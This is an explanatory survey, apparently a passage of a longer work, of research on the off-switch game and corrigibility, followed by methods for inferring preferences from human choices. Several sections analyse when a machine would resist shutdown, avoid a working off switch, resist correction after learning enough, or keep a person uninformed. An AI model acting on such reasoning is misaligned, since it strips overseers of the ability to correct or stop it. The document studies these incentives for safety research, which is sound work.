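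### A person who makes mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer one time in five, whatever the stakes, she allows a good action 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. Waiting then yields 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, which is still much better than the 1 from acting without waiting. But if the machine is 98 per cent sure that the action is good, acting without waiting yields more.

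| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 7.76 |

With these payoffs, the machine waits for the fallible person's decision only when its probability that the action is good is between 1/3 and 8/9. It acts without her if the probability is higher and switches itself off if it is lower. If the person never erred, the machine would let her decide whenever it was uncertain whether the action was good.

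Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth U is π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−βU)), where a larger β means a more reliable person. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction),

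where π′ is the slope of π and a correction is any case in which she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what her corrections would cost if they were as random as lightning. The first term is the benefit of their not being random, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty and a very unreliable passenger, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

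Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that making a machine less sure than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer to its user but makes it less valuable to them. Its value was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty lowered that value more when the machine had more possible actions, since a very unsure machine has little basis for choosing which one to propose.

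### Learning from comparisons

The original game takes the machine's beliefs about U as given. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) recasts it as a game of incomplete information with a person who may be irrational, but an irrational person there minimises her own utility, and the machine does not learn her preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this learning. The person first sends the machine comparisons, such as that she prefers a risotto with one amount of butter to a risotto with another. The machine uses these to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to make a new recipe, stay with her usual one or let her choose.

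If the person is fallible, the machine provably defers only if it is uncertain about her utility. A machine that is certain of her utility gets no information about it from her answer, so letting her decide only exposes it to her mistakes. If sending messages lowers utility at all, such a machine won't defer even to someone who never errs.

In 1,000 simulations, the machine received 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the utility function using one of four methods. With the three that kept track of uncertainty, the machine sometimes deferred. The fourth kept only the most probable utility function, which Benavoli and colleagues compare to the output of an ordinary neural network. With that method, the machine never deferred. The same result would apply to any system that discards its uncertainty before deciding.

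Some apparent mistakes arise because the question forces a choice. A person who has to pick between two options she finds incomparable may pick differently on different days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that she will then look irrational to the machine, which gives it less reason to defer. Letting her answer that she can't compare the options solves this problem. In the signalling game, her choice between two options she can't tell apart then yields a set of possible values instead of one number. A cautious machine that evaluates the set by its worst value will defer less readily than one that evaluates it by its best.

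### Neth's two objections

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences might still not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. The proof that waiting is never worse resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information, which assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

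Real machines may meet neither condition. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and designers may want machines to do the same. Such a machine can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable for large problems, so a machine that accounts for its own limits must allow for some chance of updating wrongly. Neth points out that, however small that chance is, there is some decision in which the machine should turn down free information. This defeats the guarantee, but does not show how often such decisions come up.

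The second objection is easier to put a number on. A machine is deciding whether to book a hotel, and it thinks the hotel's value to the person is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking yields 40 on average. If she always answers truthfully, letting her decide yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she prefers, because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because the machine misheard. Waiting then yields

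0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

The threshold is so low partly because these errors are as common at high stakes as at low ones. If the person's errors instead followed the formula for π(U), she would err most often when she hardly cared about the hotel, and the machine would still wait for her with an overall error rate of about 8 per cent. The stakes at which people err therefore matter more than how often they err. Under either model, though, a more confident machine will tolerate fewer errors.

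The hotel example also shows that uncertainty gives the machine a reason to listen but not always a reason to obey. At ε = 2 per cent, it would lose nothing by hearing her answer if it could then act as it chose. After a "no", it would still expect booking to yield about 2.8, so it would book anyway.

One reply is that a machine should overrule someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts that this can be rational for a machine with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was supposed to help when people can't write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the machine having the right prior over reward functions, its designers have to specify that prior instead, which may be just as hard.

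### Costly questions and repeated rounds

Freedman and Gleave examined the game's other simplifying assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. A "corrigible" machine lets people correct it or switch it off. The original game lasts one round, so a machine that shuts down loses no later chance to act. Freedman and Gleave let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions. If the person responds to the first proposal by telling the machine to shut down, the machine correctly infers that the first action is worse than doing nothing. But the second action might be good, and 99 rounds remain, so the machine stays on and proposes the second action in the next round.

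A small change fixes this: the person gets a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the machine on. A rational person will then say "shut down" only if no action the machine could take is worth having, so the machine has no reason to stay on when she says it. "Shut down" has its intended meaning only because she has a separate way to reject a proposal.

Questions also take up her time, so the best machine will sometimes act without asking, as it did when it was nearly sure what the patient wanted. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. Asking about whole plans would take fewer questions, but long plans are hard to judge, so people will make more mistakes. Very small steps can be just as hard to judge. As one reader of the post pointed out, nobody could look at the individual bits a machine sends over the internet and tell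 what they will do.

Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree. A machine that cleans a plate without permission but stops when told to is very different from one that disables the switch, although both count as "act at once" in the original game. Most of the machines in their examples also failed mildly, by pausing or looking for more information rather than going ahead with what the person had rejected.

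### What each side knows

So far the person has known everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine obtains some code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Not running the code yields 0. Running it yields:

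| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is 2, so she agrees. The average over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the best joint plan, the machine runs legacy code without asking the person and waits for her only when the code is modern, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly her interests. The four cases then average (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Legacy code is worth running on average and can do little harm, but modern code could crash an old computer, so her knowledge matters for that decision.

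It would be natural to respond by giving the person more information. If she knows everything the machine knows, it can always wait without loss. Conversely, if it knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, however, more information for the person can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

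| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only the first digit of the version number. The machine's best plan is to wait with both types of code. She agrees if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which yields 1 on average.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the machine still always waits, the average rises to 7/6, but if it runs type A at once and waits only with type B, the average is 4/3. In the second case, she can infer from being asked that the code is type B, which she should refuse on 1.0 and accept on 1.1. Knowing the type would not have changed her answer when she could not tell those versions apart. Now that she can, the machine does better by asking only about type B, so it asks her less often.

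Giving the machine less information, or more ways to communicate, can also reduce deference. In the File Deletion Game, if the machine can describe the code completely, it can always wait, and the payoff is 2. But when messages are limited, there are games in which adding one possible message turns a machine that always waits into one that almost never does. Giving the person more information can reduce deference even if she infers nothing from being asked. In that case it can also lower the payoff, which gives the machine a reason to keep her uninformed.

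When the machine defers less in these games, the person usually gets a better result, because both players know the rules and share the payoff. But someone watching a machine bypass its switch could not easily tell whether it was following the best joint plan or had misjudged her interests. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a related difficulty in which the machine privately knows how good its proposals are, while the person privately knows her preferences and must decide whether to trust or oversee the machine.

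### A machine with the wrong reward model

An off switch matters most when the machine is faulty, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a fault can remove the machine's incentive to obey the switch. In the paper's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates 2 + 52θ and takes the risky action to be worth 2 or 54.

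Both of those numbers are above 1. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its decision. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5 per cent of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no case yields more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does. The earlier proofs do not cover this machine, because they apply only to a machine with the correct probabilities for θ and the correct formula for turning θ into rewards.

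If engineers hard-wire the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting the machine down if it disobeys. But a faulty machine will avoid the place where the button works if it can. Carey tries to fix this by rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes machines that work properly shut down too. A reward equal to what the machine expected to earn by staying on makes it indifferent between the two, so even a trivial gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the machine avoid it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, not on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

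### Fully updated deference

Even without a bug, the incentive to defer may not last. Suppose the machine can disable its off switch, find out in some other way whether the action is good, and act only if it is. With the payoffs of +10 and −20, its expected payoff is 7, compared with 4.4 if it waits for a person who errs one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their result assumes the person's decision is the only source of information about U.

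*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, turns this into a general objection. Suppose a machine is considering three utility functions and believes that people know which one is right. When it starts acting on the first, people rush to switch it off, and it infers that the first is wrong. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the machine would achieve 10 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, while people would achieve 7 with the machine switched off. Guessing between the two remaining functions yields 5 on average, so letting people switch it off is better than guessing. But the machine can achieve 10 by staying on, learning from people which function is right and then pursuing it.

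Once the machine has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. A machine that foresees this already has a reason to resist correction. The essay considers making the machine believe that it can't learn anything more from watching people. But the machine would then have less reason to think that people act on the right objective, which was its reason for deferring. If it believes its remaining uncertainty can't be resolved, it acts on the average of the objectives it considers possible, as it would on a fixed objective.

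If the machine ends up with the right answer, its resistance to correction does not harm the person, because it will serve her better than she could serve herself. The objection is serious only if the machine can learn everything available and still be wrong. Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about this when they exchanged replies in the blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

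Russell replied that the objection assumes a machine that is certain of something false, which can happen only if its prior gave the truth zero probability. A machine with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. It should announce even a decision to keep observing, unless it is sure that the person would allow it. He added that if the machine settled on a utility function that gave people 99.9 per cent of what the right one would, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

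Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence would not improve its decisions enough to justify gathering it, which can be long before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule people can currently write would leave the machine's average estimate so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A machine with a perfect rule would need no off switch, but even a small error in the rule would lead the machine to stop people from correcting it.

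Russell is right that the objection holds only if the machine's assumptions contain an error. But a broad prior over preferences does not rule out every such error, because the machine also needs a rule for how preferences lead to behaviour. If that rule is wrong, more evidence can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent measures how much people would get, and a utility function that looks almost right can still give them far less if it leaves out something they need. On the other side, Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is a prediction that the argument about deference does not prove.

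*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a shutdown request is a credible signal of rare catastrophes, and that many machines that care about human preferences should therefore want to shut down when they receive one. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is catastrophic, and that people request a shutdown in 90 per cent of catastrophic cases and 1 per cent of others. A request then raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to about 8 per cent, which is enough to justify shutting down if the catastrophe is sufficiently bad. The argument holds only while the machine believes that people may have noticed something it has missed.

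### Putting deference first

Other proposals make deference part of the objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty. A finite penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction isn't enough, because some task could be valuable enough to outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore gives the instruction lexical priority, so the machine compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

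Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives: deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. He proves that a machine with this ranking waits for the person even in games like the File Deletion Game, where maximising the expected payoff would lead it to act alone. Another approach is to make the machine care about the world at most one step ahead, which gives it little reason to protect its chance to act later. However, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that such goals often reduce performance.

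Giving priority to correction can also lower the payoff. If the machine in the File Deletion Game can't tell the person which code it has, always waiting yields 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. A machine could obey every shutdown command and still do harm because the person didn't notice that she should stop it.

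## How an act becomes evidence of a preference

To update its probabilities for θ, a machine needs the probability of the person's act under each value of θ. The examples so far gave these figures. The frightened patient, for instance, reported her real priority 80 per cent of the time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a general rule for calculating them, which covers acts as different as pressing a switch and speaking a sentence.

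### The rule

The rule treats every act as a choice. The machine's designers specify a choice set, the options from which they assume the person chose, whether or not anyone showed them to her. They also specify a grounding, which translates each option into the machine behaviour it stands for. A reward function gives numbers to courses of action, so without a grounding it has nothing to say about a shout or a button press. The person is then taken to be roughly rational, which means that she chooses an option more often the more reward its behaviour would earn. The probability that she chooses option c from the set C is

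P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β · r_θ(ψ(c′))),

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for and r_θ is its reward if θ is the true parameter. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The machine multiplies this probability by its prior for θ and rescales, as Bayes' rule requires.

This model of choice is called Boltzmann rationality. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e^β, or about 2.7 when β is 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at very high β she nearly always picks the best option. The formula π(U) in the off-switch game is the special case with two options, worth U and 0.

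Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for what is good enough. Suppose a designer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best one. Of the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions about which mistakes the person makes. That is a good reason to use it when the designer knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

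| Act | Choice set | What the act stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two routes | The two routes | The route she picks |
| Demonstrating a route | Every route she could have shown | The route she shows |
| Pushing a robot's arm to correct it | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switching the machine off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Staying put from then on (doing nothing stands for carrying on) |
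| Speaking a sentence | Every sentence she might have used | Any behaviour that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| Praising or scolding | Praise or scolding | For praise, what the machine did; for scolding, what she had expected |
| Leaving a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | Any past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

Some kinds of evidence fit the rule more easily than others. To interpret a scolding, the machine has to know what the person expected, which it may never have observed. The state of a room represents what people did in the past, not anything the machine might do, and Jeon and colleagues had to alter the original method to make it fit the rule.

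### A walk round a rug

A person can reach a door in two steps by crossing a rug or in four by walking round it, and she walks round it. Each step reduces her utility by 1. The machine assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that stepping on the rug reduces her utility by a further 5 and that it has no further effect. Let β be 1.

If the rug matters, walking round is worth −4 and crossing is worth −7, so she walks round with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷), or about 0.95. If it doesn't matter, crossing is worth −2 and she walks round with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or about 0.12. Seeing her walk round therefore raises the machine's belief that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

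Suppose a chair was blocking the short way. The choice set then contains only the long way, so she takes it with probability 1 whether or not she cares about the rug, and the machine's belief that she cares stays at 0.5. But a machine that overlooks the chair still raises that belief to 0.89 after one walk, and to 0.998 after three walks with the chair in place.

### Getting β wrong

The same walk supports very different conclusions at different values of β. The belief rises only to 0.56 with β = 0.1 but reaches 0.98 with β = 2. Many researchers have nevertheless used one fixed value of β, such as 1, for every kind of evidence. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead gave people a known goal, so that any departure from the best choice counted as error, and fitted β separately to each kind of evidence.

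In their simulations, assuming a β that was too high did much more harm than assuming one that was too low. For example, if a careless person walks round the rug by accident, a machine that assumes β = 2 becomes nearly certain of a false conclusion. If a careful person avoids the rug on purpose, a machine that assumes β = 0.5 still gives the right conclusion a probability of 0.75, and can become more confident after seeing a few more walks. Fitting β also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted, but not when she was over-optimistic about what would happen. In a study, seven people gave demonstrations through controls made deliberately slippery and also answered easy comparisons. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons.

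A single β for each kind of evidence may still not be enough, because someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may pay attention to the cup and forget the rug. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore uses a separate β for each feature of the task. It also draws the person's attention to the features she neglected, then requests more demonstrations.

### Getting the choice set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies how a machine can misjudge a person's preferences when it is wrong about which options she considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A machine that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

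Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated the best route available to her across grids containing lava, and a machine that interpreted her route as a choice from a different set of options. They measured how much reward the machine lost compared with one that knew her real options. The typical loss was zero, because the error was often too small to change what the machine did. The average loss depended mainly on whether the person's options included the best route overall. When they did, the average lay between −0.04 and 0.04. Freedman and colleagues also prove that such errors cancel exactly if the person would choose the same route from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

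When the best route was in the machine's set but not in hers, the average loss was 0.228 if the machine's set included all her real options and 2.059 if it left some out. The largest single loss was 24.7. For example, the chair blocks the rug, and the person, who dislikes walking, takes the four-step route rather than a six-step one on the other side of the room. A machine whose set includes the two-step and four-step routes but not the six-step one sees her take the longest route in its set, and infers that she enjoys walking. If its set had included the six-step route, it would have seen her turn down a longer walk. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set.

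Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that a machine underestimate the options a person had rather than overestimate them. They describe someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick and, despite her best effort, spills three quarters of a cup of coffee. A machine that assumes she could have kept the cup level concludes that she wants the coffee spilled. They prove that if a person always picks the best of her real options, a machine that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward function, whereas one that assumes too few at worst learns nothing. Their method compares a demonstration only with simpler or clumsier versions of it, which in the coffee example all spill more.

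The two recommendations suit different people. In Freedman and colleagues' figures, assuming too large a set of options helped slightly when the best option was available to the person and hurt when it wasn't. So a designer can assume many options for someone crossing a room, but should assume few for someone struggling with a joystick. Waiting for the joystick user to reveal her limits takes too long, because she is trying to do well and rarely picks her worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she has two options and β = 5, she may have at most a 29 per cent chance of choosing the worse one even once in 50 attempts.

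Even a complete choice set can mislead if many of its members are nearly the same. Suppose the machine counts three nearly identical four-step routes round the rug. The formula then makes walking round more likely for someone who doesn't care about the rug, because there are more ways to do it, so the machine's belief that she cares about the rug rises only to 0.77 after her walk, instead of 0.89. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether adding similar routes affects people's choices this way. With one route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5 per cent of participants went left. When the researchers added two more routes on the right, the Boltzmann formula predicted that 23 per cent would go left, but 41 per cent did. Their alternative formula, which gives less weight to options that resemble one another, predicted 47.5 per cent, and its difference from the observed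 41 per cent could have been due to chance.

A designer could also avoid modelling how people choose. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them, so that it learns to infer the reward function from the behaviour. It can then interpret clumsy behaviour, or gestures that only signal a goal. But the true reward functions for the training examples must be known, and the people whose rewards it later infers must behave like those in the examples.

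### Adding up several kinds of evidence

The rule gives every act a probability for each θ, so the evidence from several acts can be combined by multiplying these probabilities. The walk round the rug was about eight times as likely if the rug matters as if it doesn't. Suppose the person later switches off a robot that is about to cross the rug in two steps, on an errand worth 4 to her. Letting the robot continue is worth 4 − 2 − 5 = −3 if the rug matters and 4 − 2 = 2 if it doesn't, while switching it off is worth 0. With β = 1, switching it off is also about eight times as likely if the rug matters. Together, the two acts make the odds about 64 to 1 that the rug matters, a probability of 0.98.

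Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, made this multiplication practical for neural networks. They gave demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops each their own formula. They modelled a stop as more than a choice between two options. The person becomes more likely to step in as the machine's mistakes accumulate, so the moment she chooses is evidence too. On a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible behaviour, ratings alone scored 41, comparisons 59 and demonstrations 80 in a small world with a cliff, while all four kinds together scored 100. In a moon-landing task, however, demonstrations alone scored 116 and the full mixture 94. Part of the gain from combining kinds came from having more data. When the researchers held the total amount of data fixed, one informative kind often beat a mixture in the small worlds.

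Mixing kinds of feedback protected the machine from some bad assumptions. In two of the small worlds, the machine kept at least 90 per cent of its score when it had the wrong error model for comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 per cent when it overestimated how reliable the demonstrations were. All the feedback was simulated. A simpler approach is to learn a reward function from each kind of feedback separately and average the functions. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, found that averaging matched the best single kind in one simulated running task and did no better than the single kinds did on average in another. In Baur and colleagues' cliff world, averaging scored 55.

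Multiplying the probabilities of the acts is valid only if the acts are independent given θ. The three walks are not independent, because the chair causes all of them, so a machine that multiplies their probabilities counts one misunderstanding three times.

### Choosing what to ask for

A machine that can ask for different kinds of evidence can calculate in advance which would teach it most. For each possible question it works out the expected value of

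log [ P(c | θ) / P(c) ],

where P(c) is the probability of the answer averaged over its current beliefs. This quantity, the information gain, is zero if every θ predicts the same answers. Watching one walk past the rug yields about 0.6 of a bit, where 1 bit would settle the matter. With the chair in the way it yields nothing.

Jeon and colleagues tested a similar procedure, which picked the question expected to rule out the most reward functions, on 50 simulated people in coloured grid worlds, with ten questions each. Demonstrations were the best thing to ask for while the machine had little information, but they soon stopped adding much. Comparisons were slower but became the better choice later, for fine-tuning. These simulated people never erred, though. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people erred often (low β), comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even with the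 same β for both. An unreliable demonstrator picks from a vast set of routes, most of which would reveal little about the reward, whereas the machine can design a comparison so that either answer is useful.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) again assumed that people never err, and found the same pattern at the extremes. With five pieces of evidence, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions most and stops least. With unlimited evidence, comparisons narrowed them most, because a comparison can rank any two courses of action, while a demonstration shows only that one route beats the others from the same starting point. They also proved that unlimited evidence from one environment can leave the reward function undetermined. For example, watching someone walk across a bare floor, however often, reveals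 nothing about her preferences regarding rugs. Their algorithm therefore selects informative environments before it selects questions, but it needs a teacher who already knows θ, so a machine that is still learning could not run it.

### What the choice of channel reveals

When the machine decides what kind of evidence to ask for, the person considers only that kind. If she can instead choose between correcting a robot and switching it off, doing one means declining the other. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of evidence a meta-choice and apply the same formula to it, with a separate parameter, β₀, for how carefully she makes it.

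In one simulation, a robot is heading for a goal near some lava. In one layout every available correction would take it through the lava, so the person switches it off. If the robot takes into account that she rejected those corrections, it becomes more confident that she wants to avoid lava. In another layout she corrects the robot when she could have switched it off, which shows that she cares about its reaching the goal. The robot gained more from this reasoning when the simulated person chose more carefully between the two methods. When she chose at random and the robot assumed otherwise, its conclusions were much worse than if it had ignored her choice of method.

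Real people also choose a channel for reasons that have little to do with θ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a study in which people usually preferred to rank the machine's suggestions when there were many possible actions, and to improve them slightly when the task was complex. Someone may press the off switch because it is closer than the robot's arm. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding the person's effort to the formula, which would give the machine one more thing to estimate about her.

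## Choices and demonstrated behaviour

Economists inferred preferences from choices decades before computer scientists did. They first asked whether a person's choices fit any ranking of the options. A machine also needs to check this before it tries to learn the ranking.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy, because nobody could measure the satisfaction they get from it. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. If she is consistent, she won't buy the second on a day when she could afford the first.

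Suppose a packet of tea costs 1 and a packet of coffee costs 2, and a shopper buys two packets of tea and four of coffee for 10. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys four packets of tea and two of coffee, again for 10. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only 8. She has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

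Sydney Afriat extended the test to longer records in 1967. Let xₜ be the basket she buys on occasion t and pₜ the prices. Afriat proved that some utility function in which more is better fits the whole record exactly when there are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Uₜ is the utility of the basket she bought, and λₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to her at the time. The inequality means that a more expensive basket can be better than the one she bought by at most what the extra cost was worth to her, and a cheaper one must be worse. The tea and coffee baskets would each have to be worse than the other, so no such numbers exist.

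Afriat also measured how inconsistent a record is by how far the shopper's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. The shopper's score is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In a 2014 experiment by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, 1,182 Dutch adults each divided money between two accounts 25 times, and the average score was 0.88. Most people are close to consistent in simple choices about money. But a compulsive gambler could score 1, because the test does not measure whether a ranking is good for the person who has it.

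Random utility models, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, don't require people's choices to be perfectly consistent. Each option's utility is the sum of a part that depends on what the observer can measure and a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest total. With one standard assumption about the random terms, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. In the previous section the randomness represented the person's mistakes, but McFadden's random term can represent reasons that the observer can't see. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, but a machine should act differently depending on which is true. A helpful machine would point out the cheaper peanuts to a shopper who buys the more expensive ones by mistake, but it should leave her alone if she has a reason that is missing from the data.

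### Inverse reinforcement learning

Someone driving across a city makes hundreds of decisions, each of which affects the ones that follow, whereas a shopper's basket is a single decision. In 1998 Russell proposed the problem of recovering a reward function from such sequences of decisions. Part of his motivation came from biology, where researchers who modelled a foraging bee as a reinforcement learner usually assumed that its reward was nectar. The bee might also be weighing distance, wind and predators, and Russell wanted to infer those weights from its behaviour.

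Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour in 2000. They assumed that the expert's action in every situation is at least as good as any alternative, counting the rewards that follow. This gives a set of linear inequalities that the reward function must satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because then every action is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function that satisfied the inequalities and made the expert's action beat the next best by the widest total margin, with a penalty for large rewards. The expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer this reward function to the others that fit.

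Later methods allowed for an expert who makes errors. In the Bayesian version, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published in 2007, the program keeps a posterior over reward functions, meaning the probability of each one given the expert's behaviour. The method is slow because the program usually has to approximate the posterior by sampling, and for each reward function it tries, it must work out how a person with those preferences would plan.

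The maximum-entropy version, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, looks for a single set of weights. It works as follows:

1. Describe each route by a few features, such as its length and whether it crosses the rug, and average them over the routes the person took.
2. Guess a weight for each feature. A route's reward is the weighted sum of its features.
3. Calculate what the averages would be if the person followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.
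4. Raise the weight of any feature that the person's routes contain more often than predicted, lower the weight of any that they contain less often, and repeat until the averages match.

Suppose the person walks round the rug on eight days out of ten. Crossing takes two steps and walking round takes four, and each step has a known weight of −1. If the weight for crossing the rug starts at 0, the program predicts that she will cross 88 per cent of the time. She crosses only 20 per cent of the time, so the program lowers the weight. At −1.4 it still predicts 65 per cent. The weight settles near −3.4, so the program infers that stepping on the rug is as bad for her as 3.4 extra steps.

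Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips the program had not seen, its predicted route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72 per cent for a program that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The learned weights help predict driving, but they may not reflect the drivers' preferences, since weights that reflected a habit, such as taking the same bridge, would improve the predictions just as well.

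Many departures from the best plan are systematic, but all these methods treat them as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that a program that treats systematic errors as noise may infer the wrong preferences. For example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she does this every day, a program that allows only for random error will infer that she prefers doughnuts. The paper's model infers preferences, false beliefs and biases such as short-sightedness together. In simple grid worlds, it produced much the same range of explanations as people did. However, it needs a list of possible biases, and it will mistake a bias missing from the list for a preference.

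### Comparisons and the training of chatbots

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge the results. In a comparison, she sees two options and picks one. The designer knows what she chose between, which avoids most of the trouble with choice sets. The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that people will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. To learn the reward function, a program adjusts it until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

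Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a neural network could learn a reward function from people's choices, for behaviour that nobody could easily demonstrate or write down. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips. However, a backflip is easy to recognise, and people's preferences did not conflict over what counted as one.

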